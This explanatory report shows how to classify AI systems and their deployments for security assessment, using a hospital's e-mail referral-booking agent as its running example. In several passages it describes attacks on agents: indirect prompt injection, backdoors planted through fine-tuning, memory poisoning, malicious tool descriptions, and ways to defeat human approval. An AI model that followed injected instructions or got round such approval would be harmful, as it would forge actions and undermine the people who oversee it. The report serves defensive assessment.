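# Classifying AI systems and their deployments for security risk assessment

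## What a security profile of an AI system is

A security profile of an AI system is a written record of what type of system it is, where and for what purpose an organisation uses it, which parts it has and what they connect to, and how systems of its kind go wrong. Security assessors write these profiles. They examine a system, ideally before it goes into service, and tell its owner which safeguards it needs. Profiles use set questions, and often a set list of answers, because descriptions in assessors' own words are hard to compare.

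Suppose a hospital installs an assistant that reads e-mails from family doctors and other clinics asking the hospital to see a patient, looks up the patient's record and books an appointment. The assistant reads the e-mails using a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own), which runs on a supplier's computers. One assessor describes the assistant as "text-processing software for the booking office". She worries about patient data leaving the building, and asks for encryption and a stricter contract with the supplier. Her colleague describes it as an "autonomous agent with access to clinical records". He worries that a stranger could e-mail instructions that the model would follow, and asks that a clerk approve every booking. Both assessors are competent and both descriptions are accurate, but the hospital now has two lists of safeguards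 with almost nothing in common, and it cannot tell which differences come from the assistant and which from the assessors.

Security experts may judge the same risks differently, a problem that predates AI assistants. To measure how much they differ, Miller, Appleby and colleagues had 39 experts independently assess one system in *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013). Training and experience both seem to matter. *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (2021), which covers systems in which computers run physical equipment, reports that control engineers and IT experts approach the work differently, and that most participants do no quality assurance on the result. *The Role of Diversity in Cybersecurity Risk Analysis* (2022) cites earlier studies in which novices reported disproportionately many threats of tampering, denial of service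 and information disclosure, while experts spread their findings more evenly. Two assessors of an AI system can also answer different questions because they follow different frameworks, even if each follows theirs faithfully. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) cites a count of at least 74 AI risk frameworks by the research group MIT FutureTech.

### The basic vocabulary

Most security assessments rely on six terms, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines. An asset is anything of value to an organisation, including data and reputation as well as hardware, according to NIST's *asset* entry. A threat, in the most common wording of NIST's *threat* entry, is a circumstance or event that could harm an organisation or individuals through a system, such as by unauthorised access or the destruction of information. A vulnerability is a weakness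 that a threat could exploit or trigger. Because NIST's *vulnerability* entry includes the word "trigger", the definition covers accidents as well as attacks. A control is a safeguard or countermeasure, which NIST's *security control* entry links to protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. This means keeping information from the wrong people, correct, and available to those who need it. Impact is how bad the loss of any of these three properties would be, which ASPR's *Appendix B*, a glossary from the US health department's preparedness office, expresses as low, moderate or high. Risk combines that impact with the likelihood that the harmful event occurs.

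In the hospital, the patient records are an asset and the stranger's e-mail is a threat. The vulnerability is that the model may follow instructions in text it should only read. The clerk's approval is a control. The impact is that a wrong booking might delay one patient's treatment. The risk depends on both this impact and how often anyone would try to exploit the vulnerability.

Terms such as "risk" and "threat" need to be defined in advance. The "risk" entry in NIST's *Glossary* collects more than two dozen wordings from different documents, most of which combine impact and likelihood. One NIST report, however, uses "threat" for the likelihood of a harmful event and "risk" for the impact of an exploited vulnerability. NIST warns readers not to treat the glossary's entries as "official" or "preferred" definitions. An assessor who writes "high threat" may therefore mean that an attack would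 be serious or that one is likely, and a colleague can't tell which without knowing the source of her definition.

Three further terms describe what an AI system does. Predictive AI classifies, scores or forecasts from data; NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page from its project on security controls for AI, gives screening job applications and underwriting credit as examples. Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images, in response to a user's request. An AI agent chooses actions and carries them out with limited human supervision, through tools such as a mail client or a database. NIST lists systems of several cooperating agents separately. These types often overlap, since many agents contain a generative model and an agent may also use a predictive one. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a draft outline, lets organisations that run several types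 combine the overlays (sets of adjustments to a standard list of controls) for each.

### Definitions, trees, facets and profiles

The simplest way to classify systems is with a definition, which a system either meets or doesn't. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach the Switch. Its example is a definition from the engineering body IEEE that requires a system to decide by independent inference and to adapt to its context. This excludes software that only arranges information for a human decision-maker and does not adapt. A definition of this kind can determine whether a system needs an AI assessment at all. Some definitions are too broad even for that. One from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, quoted in the same paper, includes "the entire political and economic environment" of a system's use, which gives an assessor no clear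 boundary.

A tree-shaped taxonomy assigns each item to one branch through a fixed sequence of questions, in which each answer determines the next question. *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) reproduces a tree of software flaws by Landwehr and colleagues. The tree first separates intentional flaws from inadvertent ones, then divides the intentional ones into malicious and non-malicious, and classes viruses as Trojan horses that replicate. This structure works tolerably when one distinction clearly comes first, but with AI systems it is hard to say which distinction that would be. A tree that divides systems by model type and then by sector has to repeat the sector question under every type, and anyone who wants a list of all the hospital systems must gather them from every branch.

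A faceted classification has no order. Each facet is a question with a fixed list of answers, and the assessor records the answers side by side. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses two facets, autonomy and impact. The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero has high autonomy and low impact. A missile-defence system also has high autonomy but a different level of impact, and recording the two facets separately makes this easy to see. Larger schemes work the same way. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) describes threats to agents along four dimensions: the part of the agent affected (such as its memory or tools), the boundary involved (such as between an agent and a human, or between two agents), the security property violated, and the architecture of the systems in which researchers have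 reported the problem. The boundary labels mark where information or authority crosses between zones of trust but not the order of the crossings, so an assessor who needs to know how an attack unfolds has to record that separately.

Many regulators prefer to classify AI systems by risk level. Mökander and colleagues call this model the Ladder and illustrate it with the five levels of Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which run from no special measures to a complete or partial ban. A ladder is in effect a single facet with its answers in order of severity. The level is a poor place to start because it is a conclusion. To place the referral assistant on level three, someone must already have worked out what could go wrong and how badly, and the number three does not record that reasoning. Two systems that need different controls can share a level, one because it leaks data and the other because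 it can act on forged instructions.

An assessor produces a security profile by answering the classification's questions for one particular system. Every organisation that adopts the classification uses the same blank form. Besides the facet answers, the profile must name the system's actual supplier and database, which no fixed list of answers could contain in advance.

### Why facets, and why only a few

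The case for facets is partly arithmetic. Take six facets with three possible answers each. Together they distinguish

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3⁶ = 729

kinds of system, yet the designers of the form have to define only 6 × 3 = 18 answers. A tree that drew the same distinctions would need a question at every fork: one at the top, then 3, 9, 27, 81 and finally 243, which makes 364 in all. The question that happened to come last would appear 243 times, and a change to its wording would mean 243 corrections.

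The 729 combinations are also a reason not to have many facets. Nobody will write separate guidance for each one, let alone test it. An organisation with 100 AI systems would leave at least 629 combinations empty, and most of the rest would hold only one or two systems, too few to learn much from. A seventh facet raises the total to 2,187. The total grows faster in real schemes, because their facets often have more than three answers. The largest framework Aiken tested, an early version of one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has nine dimensions. Even without the industrial sector, which has a long list of its own, the other eight give 18,144 combinations if each question allows one answer.

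The solution is to attach guidance to single answers and to the few combinations that matter. Six facets with three answers each need at most 18 notes for single answers. The facets also form 15 pairs with nine combinations of answers each, so there are 135 pairwise combinations to check, though most will need no note. One that does is an assistant that both reads e-mail from strangers and can change the appointment book, because it gives a stranger a possible route to the appointment book. Mökander and colleagues give a milder example. Healthcare usually counts as a critical sector, but a hospital's system for tracking staff hours need not be critical, so the answer about sector is misleading unless the assessor reads it together with the answer about function.

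Longer forms also reduce agreement between assessors. If two assessors agree on any one facet 90 per cent of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all six facets in about 53 per cent of cases (0.9⁶) and on all nine facets of a longer form in about 39 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and real disagreements probably cluster in the harder questions, but adding questions will still lower overall agreement. Aiken gives three other practical reasons to limit the number of dimensions: extra ones make a form longer and more complex, require technical information that suppliers often don't share, and make systems harder to compare.

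### What a classification has to pass

Even a small set of facets can be badly chosen. Howard and Longstaff say the categories of a security taxonomy should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. Mökander and colleagues say a classification of AI systems should be fit for its purpose, simple and clear, and stable over time. For a security assessor, these criteria reduce to four requirements.

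The classes must rest on facts that an assessor can observe. She can check in the system's settings whether the assistant can write to the appointment book without a person's approval, but whether it is "highly autonomous" is a matter of opinion. One of Aiken's frameworks therefore replaces high, medium and low autonomy with labels for whether the system flags information, produces a decision or carries out an action by itself. A statement about write access is also much harder to slant than an opinion about autonomy. This matters because, as Mökander and colleagues point out, executives under pressure to cut costs may not want too many warnings, and developers may prefer to deal with a risk quietly within their own project.

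The answers must also cover every case. Howard and Longstaff fault the Landwehr taxonomy for its several "other" categories, which suggest that the named ones are incomplete. They also show why a bare list of attack names fails. A virus may contain a logic bomb (code that lies dormant until some condition sets it off), so the two entries overlap, and real attackers combine methods. Facets reduce the overlap but do not eliminate it. If a system both predicts and generates, the form needs a rule about whether the assessor may tick two answers. It probably also needs an "unknown" answer. Aiken found that classifying technical characteristics takes more information than is usually available, and a hospital that rents its model from a supplier lacks that information.

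Different people must be able to apply the classes in the same way, which Howard and Longstaff call being repeatable. CSET's *Testing Frameworks for the Classification of AI Systems* says that a framework is of little use if it does not lead users to consistent, accurate answers. Designers cannot assume this consistency, since the lay respondents in Aiken's survey often failed to reach it. Consistency is also not enough, because assessors can agree about a property that is irrelevant to security, such as the colour of an assistant's logo.

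The last requirement is therefore that an answer change what the assessor does next. If "the model runs at a supplier" and "the model runs in the hospital" lead to the same threats and the same controls, the profile should omit the question of where the model runs. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which grew out of audits of more than fifty AI systems, illustrates this requirement in practice. It is designed for test plans that need a bounded scope for each area and for reports that must trace each finding to an obligation.

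No classification scheme meets every criterion. Howard and Longstaff call a taxonomy an approximation of reality and expect even a satisfactory one to fall short somewhere, while Mökander and colleagues see a trade-off between fitness for purpose, simplicity and stability, in which multidimensional schemes give up some simplicity and stability. Names can also change when the systems do not. In October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence", NIST renamed its project *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (COSAiS) to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), and the "AI agents" in its list of use cases became "SI agents". A profile that records what a system can do will survive such a renaming better than one that records only its label.

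### The referral assistant's profile

The hospital's two assessors can now start again from the same facts. The assistant receives referral e-mails from outside the hospital, which does not control what the senders write. A supplier hosts the language model that interprets these e-mails. The assistant can look up patient records and book appointments.

The profile has four blocks: type, deployment, components and failure modes. An assessor fills in the first three using information from the system itself and the people who run it. Failure modes are the ways the system can do harm or stop working, with or without an attacker. They depend on the other three blocks, so if the hospital's assistant could no longer make bookings, some of them would no longer apply. Controls and a risk rating come afterwards and have no block of their own.

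| Block | Question for the assessor | Entry for the referral assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Type | What kind of AI system is it, and how much does it do by itself? | |
| Deployment | Where does the hospital use it, for what, and what follows if it fails? | |
| Components | Which models, data, tools and permissions does it have? | |
| Failure modes | In which known ways could this system do harm or stop working? | |

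## Classifying the system by type and architecture

The type block of the profile records what kind of AI system this is and how much it does by itself. Most assessors would like to choose the kind from a short list, and NIST has two such lists.

NIST AI 100-2e2025, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, divides AI systems into predictive and generative. The two types give an attacker different opportunities. A predictive system returns a score or a label from a fixed set, so an attacker who controls its input can make it return the wrong one but can usually do little else. A generative model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so anyone who writes the material can try to insert instructions.

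This division has no category for a system that acts. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues point out in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that when a language model only writes, many of its failures end with the text unless a person or another program acts on it. An agent acts on its own output. For example, an e-mail influences the model's reasoning, which leads to a booking that the model may read the following week. NIST therefore proposes five use cases for its overlay project: adapting and using a generative assistant, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, using a single agent, using several agents together, and security controls for AI developers. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often on an organisation's own data. By October 2026 NIST had released an outline of the overlay for predictive AI only, so the hospital has no overlay yet for a system like its own.

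The first four use cases are types of system, but the fifth is a role, that of the developer. NIST describes it as a mapping between its catalogue of controls and its guidance for people who build models, and systems of all four types have developers. A company that builds and runs its own agent therefore belongs under both the third use case and the fifth. A hospital that fine-tunes a purchased model does part of a developer's work while remaining a user. The list works for dividing up guidance, but an assessor who could pick only one entry would have to choose between what the system is and what her employer does to it. She can avoid this by recording separately in the system's profile who can alter the model.

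### The OECD framework

The fullest faceted scheme in general use is the *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*, which the OECD (2022) published in February 2022. The early version that Aiken tested had nine dimensions. The published one has five, each with several characteristics under it:

- People & Planet covers who uses the system, whom it affects, whether those people can opt out, and what it does to their rights and well-being.
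- Economic Context covers the sector, the business function, the scale of use and whether the function is critical.
- Data & Input covers where the data come from, whether people or machines collect them, and their structure and format.
- AI Model covers the technical type and whether its builders used expert knowledge, machine learning or both.
- Task & Output covers what the system does, such as recognising or forecasting, and how autonomously it acts on the result.

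The OECD also separates AI "in the lab", before deployment, from AI "in the field". All five dimensions apply in the field, but only the last three apply in the lab. The distinction is useful to a buyer because one heading can need two answers. Under Data & Input, the hospital's assistant has both the text on which the supplier trained the model and the referral e-mails that arrive every morning. An attacker needs access to the supplier's sources, probably months in advance, to tamper with the training text, but needs only the hospital's e-mail address to tamper with the referrals.

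The OECD wrote the framework for policymakers, so it only partly meets a security assessor's needs. The first two dimensions belong in the profile's deployment block. The other three are closer to an assessor's questions but leave out details she needs. "Provenance of data and inputs" covers the fact that referrals come from outside, but not whether the sender's wording reaches a model that might follow it as an instruction. "Action autonomy" covers how far the system acts alone, but not whose account it acts under. The core characteristics don't include memory between sessions.

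The OECD's web page for the framework still directs readers to the original report and mentions no new edition. The OECD has, however, updated its definition of an AI system, partly to account for generative AI, and *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (OECD, 2026) maps the features that people most often ascribe to agents onto that definition. The framework's questions date from 2022, so an organisation that adopts it today has to add its own questions about agents.

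### Which facts change the attack surface

A system's attack surface is everything through which an attacker can reach or influence it. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and divided an agent's attack surface into eight parts. Four belong to the working agent: its goal and current state, its reasoning and planning, its memory and knowledge, and its actions and tools. The fifth, policy and logic, consists of the instructions and constraints that govern the agent. The other three are the infrastructure, the supply chain, and governance and oversight. Attacks enter or spread across the boundaries between zones of trust. An agent has such boundaries with humans, other agents, tools and services, its environment, its infrastructure, its supply chain, and those who govern it.

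These categories work well for sorting attacks but are awkward for questioning a supplier. Every agent has reasoning and planning, so asking whether a system has them yields no useful information. The boundaries can also be hard to apply consistently. A malicious referral could count as crossing from the environment, because a stranger wrote it, or from a tool, because a mail program delivered it. Baek and colleagues allow several boundaries for injected instructions, and in one worked example they choose the tool boundary because a tool returned the text. An assessor does better to record facts about how the system is built and work out the boundaries from them. Nine such facts seem to matter most.

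The first question is who hosts the model and who can alter it. If a supplier does both, the hospital may find that the model behaves differently from one day to the next, and an attacker who gets into the supplier's systems may reach all its customers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that almost all of the 30 prominent agents it examined depend on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A single faulty update could therefore affect many products. Hosting the model in the hospital removes the dependence on the supplier's servers, but the hospital's own administrators, or an intruder with their rights, can then replace the model. A model that a hospital can run itself is also often one that anybody can download, which lets an attacker practise on an identical copy. Attackers without inside knowledge can also do harm. Of the 22 attack experiments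 that Baek and colleagues examined in detail, 13 assume an attacker who works from outside and five assume one with inside knowledge of the target.

Fine-tuning, the second fact, exposes the system to attacks through its training data. Someone who can add examples to that data may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when a certain trigger appears in its input. In BadAgent (2024), an experiment covered in the same review, Wang and colleagues inserted such backdoors into agents. Ordinary testing can miss them because the testers don't know the trigger. Fine-tuning also creates a privacy risk, since an attacker can sometimes extract training data from a model. If the hospital never fine-tunes the model on patient letters, it avoids both risks from its own data, but it can do little about those from the supplier's training data.

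Many systems use retrieval: they fetch documents or records from a store and add them to the model's input along with the request. An attacker who can write to the store can plant material that the model will treat as reliable. AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024) demonstrated this by poisoning agents' memories and knowledge bases. An assessor's level of concern about retrieval should depend on who can edit the store. A list of clinic opening hours that one manager maintains is a far smaller concern than a patient record that accumulates letters from other institutions.

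The most important of the nine questions is probably whether outsiders can put text in front of the model. If they can, the system is exposed to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail, web page or file and the model follows them as if its owner had given them. AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues built in 2024, contains 97 ordinary tasks in settings such as e-mail and banking, and 629 security cases in which the data that a tool returns may carry an attacker's instructions. Staufer and colleagues report that in 2025 security researchers found the problem in a real product, Perplexity's AI browser Comet, which could take commands from web pages. Strangers can't use this route against a system that reads only what hospital staff write, unless the staff paste in strangers' text.

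Memory across sessions lets a malicious message affect what an AI system does in later sessions. AgentLAB (Jiang et al., 2026), a set of 644 attack cases, includes two-stage attacks in which the attacker plants a false memory and the agent retrieves it and acts on it during a later task. Without memory, the assistant in principle handles each e-mail independently of earlier ones. But it can have memory even if the supplier's memory setting is off. If it writes a free-text note into a booking and reads that note when the patient's next referral arrives, the appointment book serves as its memory.

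The harm an attacker can do also depends on the system's tools. With a tool that only reads, an attacker can distort what the model tells a person. With one that writes, he can change the appointment book, and with one that sends, he can get patient data out of the hospital. Combinations of tools need particular care. The hospital may separately allow the assistant to look up a record and to e-mail a clinic, without noticing that the two together let it send any record to anyone. Tools also supply text that the model reads. An agent typically picks its tools by reading their descriptions, and MCPTox (Wang et al., 2026) tested what happens when those descriptions contain malicious instructions, using 353 real tools from 45 live servers. The servers used the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, which 20 of the 30 agents in the Index support.

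The seventh fact is whose credentials the system uses. If the assistant logs in as a clerk, an injected instruction can make it do anything the clerk is allowed to do, and the result will be logged under her name. If the assistant has its own account that can only create bookings, the same instruction can't make it cancel a clinic. An attacker who steals the login can use the account's permissions without deceiving the model.

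Human approval, the eighth fact, breaks the direct path from an injected instruction to an action, but the attacker can then target the approver. Baek and colleagues list misleading recommendations and floods of approval requests among the ways to defeat oversight. The assessor should therefore ask what the approver sees. A clerk who reads the original referral next to the proposed booking can catch a forgery, but the assistant's summary alone is unreliable because the attacker has already influenced the assistant.

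### One agent or several

The last of the nine facts is how many agents there are and how they are arranged. A single agent has no other agents to deceive, but it holds all the authority. Baek and colleagues distinguish four arrangements of multiple agents. In a hierarchy, one agent assigns work to the rest, so an attacker who compromises it can direct them all. In a pipeline, each agent passes its result to the next. These handovers are natural places for checks, but anything a check misses looks like ordinary work to the next agent. Agents that collaborate as equals can correct one another's mistakes unless an attacker impersonates one of them or several collude. In a dynamic arrangement, the agents or their connections change during the task, which makes it hard to establish afterwards who authorised what.

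The experiments don't support ranking these arrangements from safest to most dangerous. AiTM (He et al., 2025) tested attacks that intercept messages between agents and found chains, in which each agent talks only to its neighbours, particularly vulnerable. MAMA (Liu et al., 2026) measured how much personal information one agent could extract from another and found that chains were generally among the arrangements that leaked less. Both results can be right, because the attackers had different powers and the researchers measured different harms. A hospital that cares most about confidentiality might therefore choose a chain, which a hospital worried about forged instructions should avoid.

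Baek and colleagues use the label M, "multi-agent, topology not reliably classifiable", when they can't determine how the agents are arranged, and they apply it to more than a third of their 32 families of threats. If specialists can't always determine the arrangement from published research, an assessor with only a supplier's brochure needs the same option. "Several agents, arrangement unknown" is also more informative than "unknown", because it identifies messages between agents as a possible route of attack. The assessor will also have less evidence about these systems, since only six of the 22 experiments tested several agents, while 16 tested single agents.

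### How much the system does by itself

Designers usually answer the block's second question with a scale of levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The right-hand column below applies these definitions to the hospital's booking office.

| Level | The user's role | In the booking office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk handles each referral and asks the assistant for help when she wants it |
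| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the assistant share the referrals, and she can take over its work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The assistant handles the referrals and asks the clerk for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant turns to the clerk only when it is stuck or needs her to sign off an action |
| 5 | Observer | The clerk can read the log and switch the assistant off |

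This scale is useful because an assessor can check most of it by looking at what the clerk can do. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the designer's decision, separate from the agent's capability and from its reach, which they call agency. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has dozens of tools but keeps asking its user for guidance has low autonomy and high agency.

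Other scales mix these properties or define them differently. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades autonomy by the range of tasks a system can carry out, from a single automated task up to all tasks without oversight. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy use capability tests, which measure how well an agent performs rather than how involved its user is. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates what an agent can do separately from how much autonomy its organisation allows it, and the first rating informs the second but does not determine it. In a security profile, the permitted autonomy describes normal operation, and the capability becomes relevant if a restriction fails.

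A level number means little unless the reader knows which scale it comes from. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places its agents at level 2, although they sent e-mails, ran commands on a computer and managed files by themselves. It uses the scale from Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), on which an agent reaches level 3 only if it can recognise when to hand control back to a human. An assessor who knew only the scale of Feng and colleagues would take "level 2" to mean an agent that works closely with its user.

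The referral assistant is hard to place even when the scheme is named. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In the hospital that would be the family doctor who sends the e-mail, but he has no control over the assistant, so the profile has to say that "user" means the clerk. A bigger difficulty is that level 4 covers both an assistant that asks the clerk to approve every booking and one that books freely and asks only when it is stuck. The hospital's two assessors disagreed about this very point, so the level can't replace the separate question about approval. Feng and colleagues also note that level 4 and level 5 agents carry similar risks if a simple approval lets the level 4 agent do what the level 5 agent does alone.

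They also propose a way to measure the level. Testers choose a success rate and have the agent attempt a set of tasks without help. If it reaches that rate, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, they repeat the tasks with a person who may approve or reject actions, then with one who may also give advice, and so on, until the agent reaches the rate. The least human involvement it needs to do so determines its level. Testing one agent could take five rounds, and most hospitals won't pay for that many. Some measurement would still be useful, because respondents in Aiken's survey judged a system's impact more reliably than its autonomy.

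### What suppliers make public

The 2025 AI Agent Index is a fair test of whether an assessor could fill in the type block through desk research, since Staufer and colleagues tried to do much the same for 30 agents. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, using public documents and corrections from the developers, as of 31 December 2025. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17 per cent.

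The gaps are concentrated in safety and evaluation, where 135 of the 240 fields had no public information. If both counts treat blanks alike, the other 1,110 fields had only 92 gaps, about 8 per cent. In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) also found that developers wrote plenty about what their agents could do but little about how they managed the risks.

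The Index only partly covers the nine architectural facts. It has fields for the underlying model, the sources an agent can observe, its memory, the tools it can use to change things, and the actions that need approval. It has no dedicated fields for fine-tuning, whose credentials the agent uses, or how several agents are arranged. Suppliers may publish these details somewhere, but we can't determine from the Index whether they do.

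A more basic obstacle is that one product can be deployed at different levels. Staufer and colleagues use the scale of Feng and colleagues, and they often had to give a product a range of levels. The coding agent Claude Code runs from level 1 to level 4, depending on whether its user has switched on automatic approval. For platforms on which businesses build their own agents, Staufer and colleagues documented the most capable agent a customer could readily configure. HubSpot's Breeze platform, for example, requires approval of actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically can work without approval, at level 5. Once deployed, six of the 30 products can start in response to an event such as a new e-mail and run at levels 3 to 5 with no human involved. The referral assistant is a system of this sort. The hospital can learn what such a product is capable of from public information,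 but it needs to check its own settings to determine what it has installed.

Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so an entry about approval is based on what the supplier has written and doesn't show whether the approval works. They also left out agents built for a single field, so the Index contains nothing quite like a hospital booking system. Public documents are probably enough to establish the coarse type and often the family of model. For the rest, the assessor has to question the supplier and inspect the configuration. The researchers received substantive comments from only four of the 30, but the assessor may get more answers because her hospital is a paying customer.

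### Few types or many facts

A short list of types avoids the drawbacks of a long form. An assessor can assign a type in minutes, a hospital can count its systems by type, and anyone can see which NIST overlays to consult.

But these types don't group systems by risk. Suppose the hospital has a second agent, which reads the staff rota that its own managers maintain and saves a weekly summary to one folder. It is a single agent, like the referral assistant, but outsiders can't feed it text and the worst it can do is write a bad summary. A chatbot that reads web pages and remembers earlier conversations is a generative assistant, not an agent, but an assessor should be more concerned about it than about the rota agent when it comes to untrusted input and memory. The boundary between the types is also unclear. *Separating Capability from Permission* describes systems at the second of its five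 capability levels as ones that "may qualify" as agents, and it counts systems as agents without reservation only from the third level up.

Accuracy should take priority over speed, because a security assessment that misses the stranger's e-mail has failed. The assessor can still keep the type, as long as she derives it from the facts. She checks for a multi-agent system first, then a single agent, then generative AI, then predictive AI. She records the first type that fits and notes any others beside it. This requires no extra judgement and still leads her to the right guidance.

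An organisation with hundreds of systems can also save time by asking two of the nine questions first: whether outsiders can get text into the model's input, and whether the system can write or send anything. If both answers are yes, the other seven questions are urgent. This shortcut will miss some dangers, such as a backdoor in a model that only staff use, so it is suitable for deciding which systems to assess first, not which to skip.

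For the referral assistant, the answer to both questions is yes, because nobody approves its bookings and it makes them through an account it shares with the whole booking office. The hospital could answer every question itself except the one about the supplier's training of the model.

| Question | Entry for the referral assistant | Main surface or boundary affected |
|---|---|---|
| What type of system is it? | Single agent, built on a generative model | |
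| Who hosts the model, and who can alter it? | The supplier does both | Supply chain |
| Has anyone fine-tuned it? | Not the hospital; unknown for the supplier | Supply chain; reasoning and planning |
| Does it retrieve documents or records? | Yes, the patient's record | Memory and knowledge |
| Can outsiders put text in front of the model? | Yes, through referral e-mails | Boundary with the environment or tools |
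| Does it remember anything between sessions? | The memory setting is off, but it can read notes it wrote in earlier bookings | Memory and knowledge |
| Can its tools write or send? | It writes to the appointment book and cannot send e-mail | Boundary with tools; actions and tools |
| Whose credentials does it use? | The booking office's shared account | Boundary with tools; infrastructure |
| Does a person approve its actions? | No; a clerk steps in only when it cannot identify the patient | Boundary with humans; oversight |
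| How many agents are there, and in what arrangement? | One | No boundary with other agents |
| How much does it do by itself? | Level 4 on the scale of Feng and colleagues, counting the clerk as the user | Governance and oversight |

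## Classifying the deployment by sector, function and consequence

The type block of the profile would look much the same if a hairdresser had bought the assistant, so the deployment block has to record the difference in consequences. A forged booking at the hairdresser's wastes half an hour, but one at the hospital can keep a patient with a tumour from seeing a specialist for weeks.

A single field marked "sector" mixes three facts about a deployment: the organisation's line of business (industry), the job the system does there (function), and the harm that follows when the system fails or someone misuses it (consequence). These facts vary independently. The hospital's payroll software is in the same industry as the referral assistant but does the same job as a bank's payroll software. A bank's assistant that books meetings with mortgage advisers does nearly the same job as the referral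 assistant, but its mistakes are unlikely to injure anyone. The OECD framework also separates such facts.

The US government faces the same problem with its own departments, since some have one mission and others have several. *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008) therefore sorts much of the government's information by the mission it serves, such as health or disaster management, regardless of which department holds it.

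### Four lists applied to one hospital

An assessor can choose from several standard lists of sectors, but they classify different things. The United Nations' industrial classification, ISIC, sorts organisations by economic activity, mainly for statistics. The US list of critical infrastructure sectors covers industries whose disruption would harm the whole country. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, names sectors in which organisations above a certain size have security duties. Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that the Act treats as high-risk.

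The table applies all four to the referral assistant and to the software that controls an infusion pump in the same hospital. The pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate.

| List | What it sorts | Referral assistant | Infusion-pump controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | Organisations, by economic activity | Hospital activities | Hospital activities |
| US critical infrastructure sectors | Industries that the country depends on | Healthcare and public health | Healthcare and public health |
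| NIS2 | Organisations, by sector and size | Health | Health |
| AI Act, Annex III | Uses of AI | Probably not listed | Not listed, but the Act's rules on regulated products may make it high-risk |

The first three lists can't distinguish the two systems because they classify the hospital. The classification under those lists would also change if the hospital paid an outside company to run its booking office, since that company belongs to another industry. The classification under Annex III would probably stay the same, because the assistant's purpose would not change.

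Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Two entries under essential services come close to describing the assistant. One covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for services such as healthcare, and the other covers systems that triage emergency patients. The assistant does neither as long as it only books the appointments that doctors request. If the hospital let it turn down referrals, it might become a high-risk system even if its industry and architecture stayed the same. The profile therefore needs to describe the function more precisely than "patient administration", so that a reader would notice such a change.

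The duties that come with the high-risk label don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One of them requires developers to make a high-risk system secure throughout its life and able to withstand outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance, according to *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), written for Irish public bodies by the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE).

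A deployment's absence from Annex III doesn't mean its security risk is low. EU lawmakers chose the listed uses for their danger to people's health, safety and rights, which overlaps only partly with the harm an intruder could cause through theft or forgery. The assistant is probably not on the list, yet it can open patient records, so the assessor needs another method to rate the consequences of an attack on it.

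### Rating the consequence

US federal agencies have such a method in a standard known as FIPS 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). It excludes national security systems, and private organisations may adopt it voluntarily. The assessor lists the types of information on a system. For each type, she rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, on a scale of three levels:

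- Low means a limited effect. The organisation still performs its main functions, though noticeably less well, and any harm to people is minor.
- Moderate means a serious effect. The organisation performs its main functions much less effectively, or people suffer significant harm short of death or life-threatening injury.
- High means a severe or catastrophic effect. The organisation can't perform at least one of its main functions, or people die or suffer life-threatening injuries.

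The system as a whole then takes the highest level that any of its information types has for each property. If a system holds information types 1 to n, with levels C, I and A for the three properties, its security category is

{confidentiality: max(C₁, …, Cₙ), integrity: max(I₁, …, Iₙ), availability: max(A₁, …, Aₙ)}.

NIST illustrates the rule with a power plant whose control system distributes electricity to a military installation. The system holds live sensor data and routine administrative information. Confidentiality is rated not applicable for the sensor data because it doesn't need to be secret, but integrity and availability are rated high because false or missing readings would be catastrophic. The administrative information is rated low in all three categories. Taking the highest rating in each category gives the system low confidentiality, high integrity and high availability.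 The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a breach could also reveal how the control system works. Managers can therefore raise a calculated level if they see a danger that the list of information types misses.

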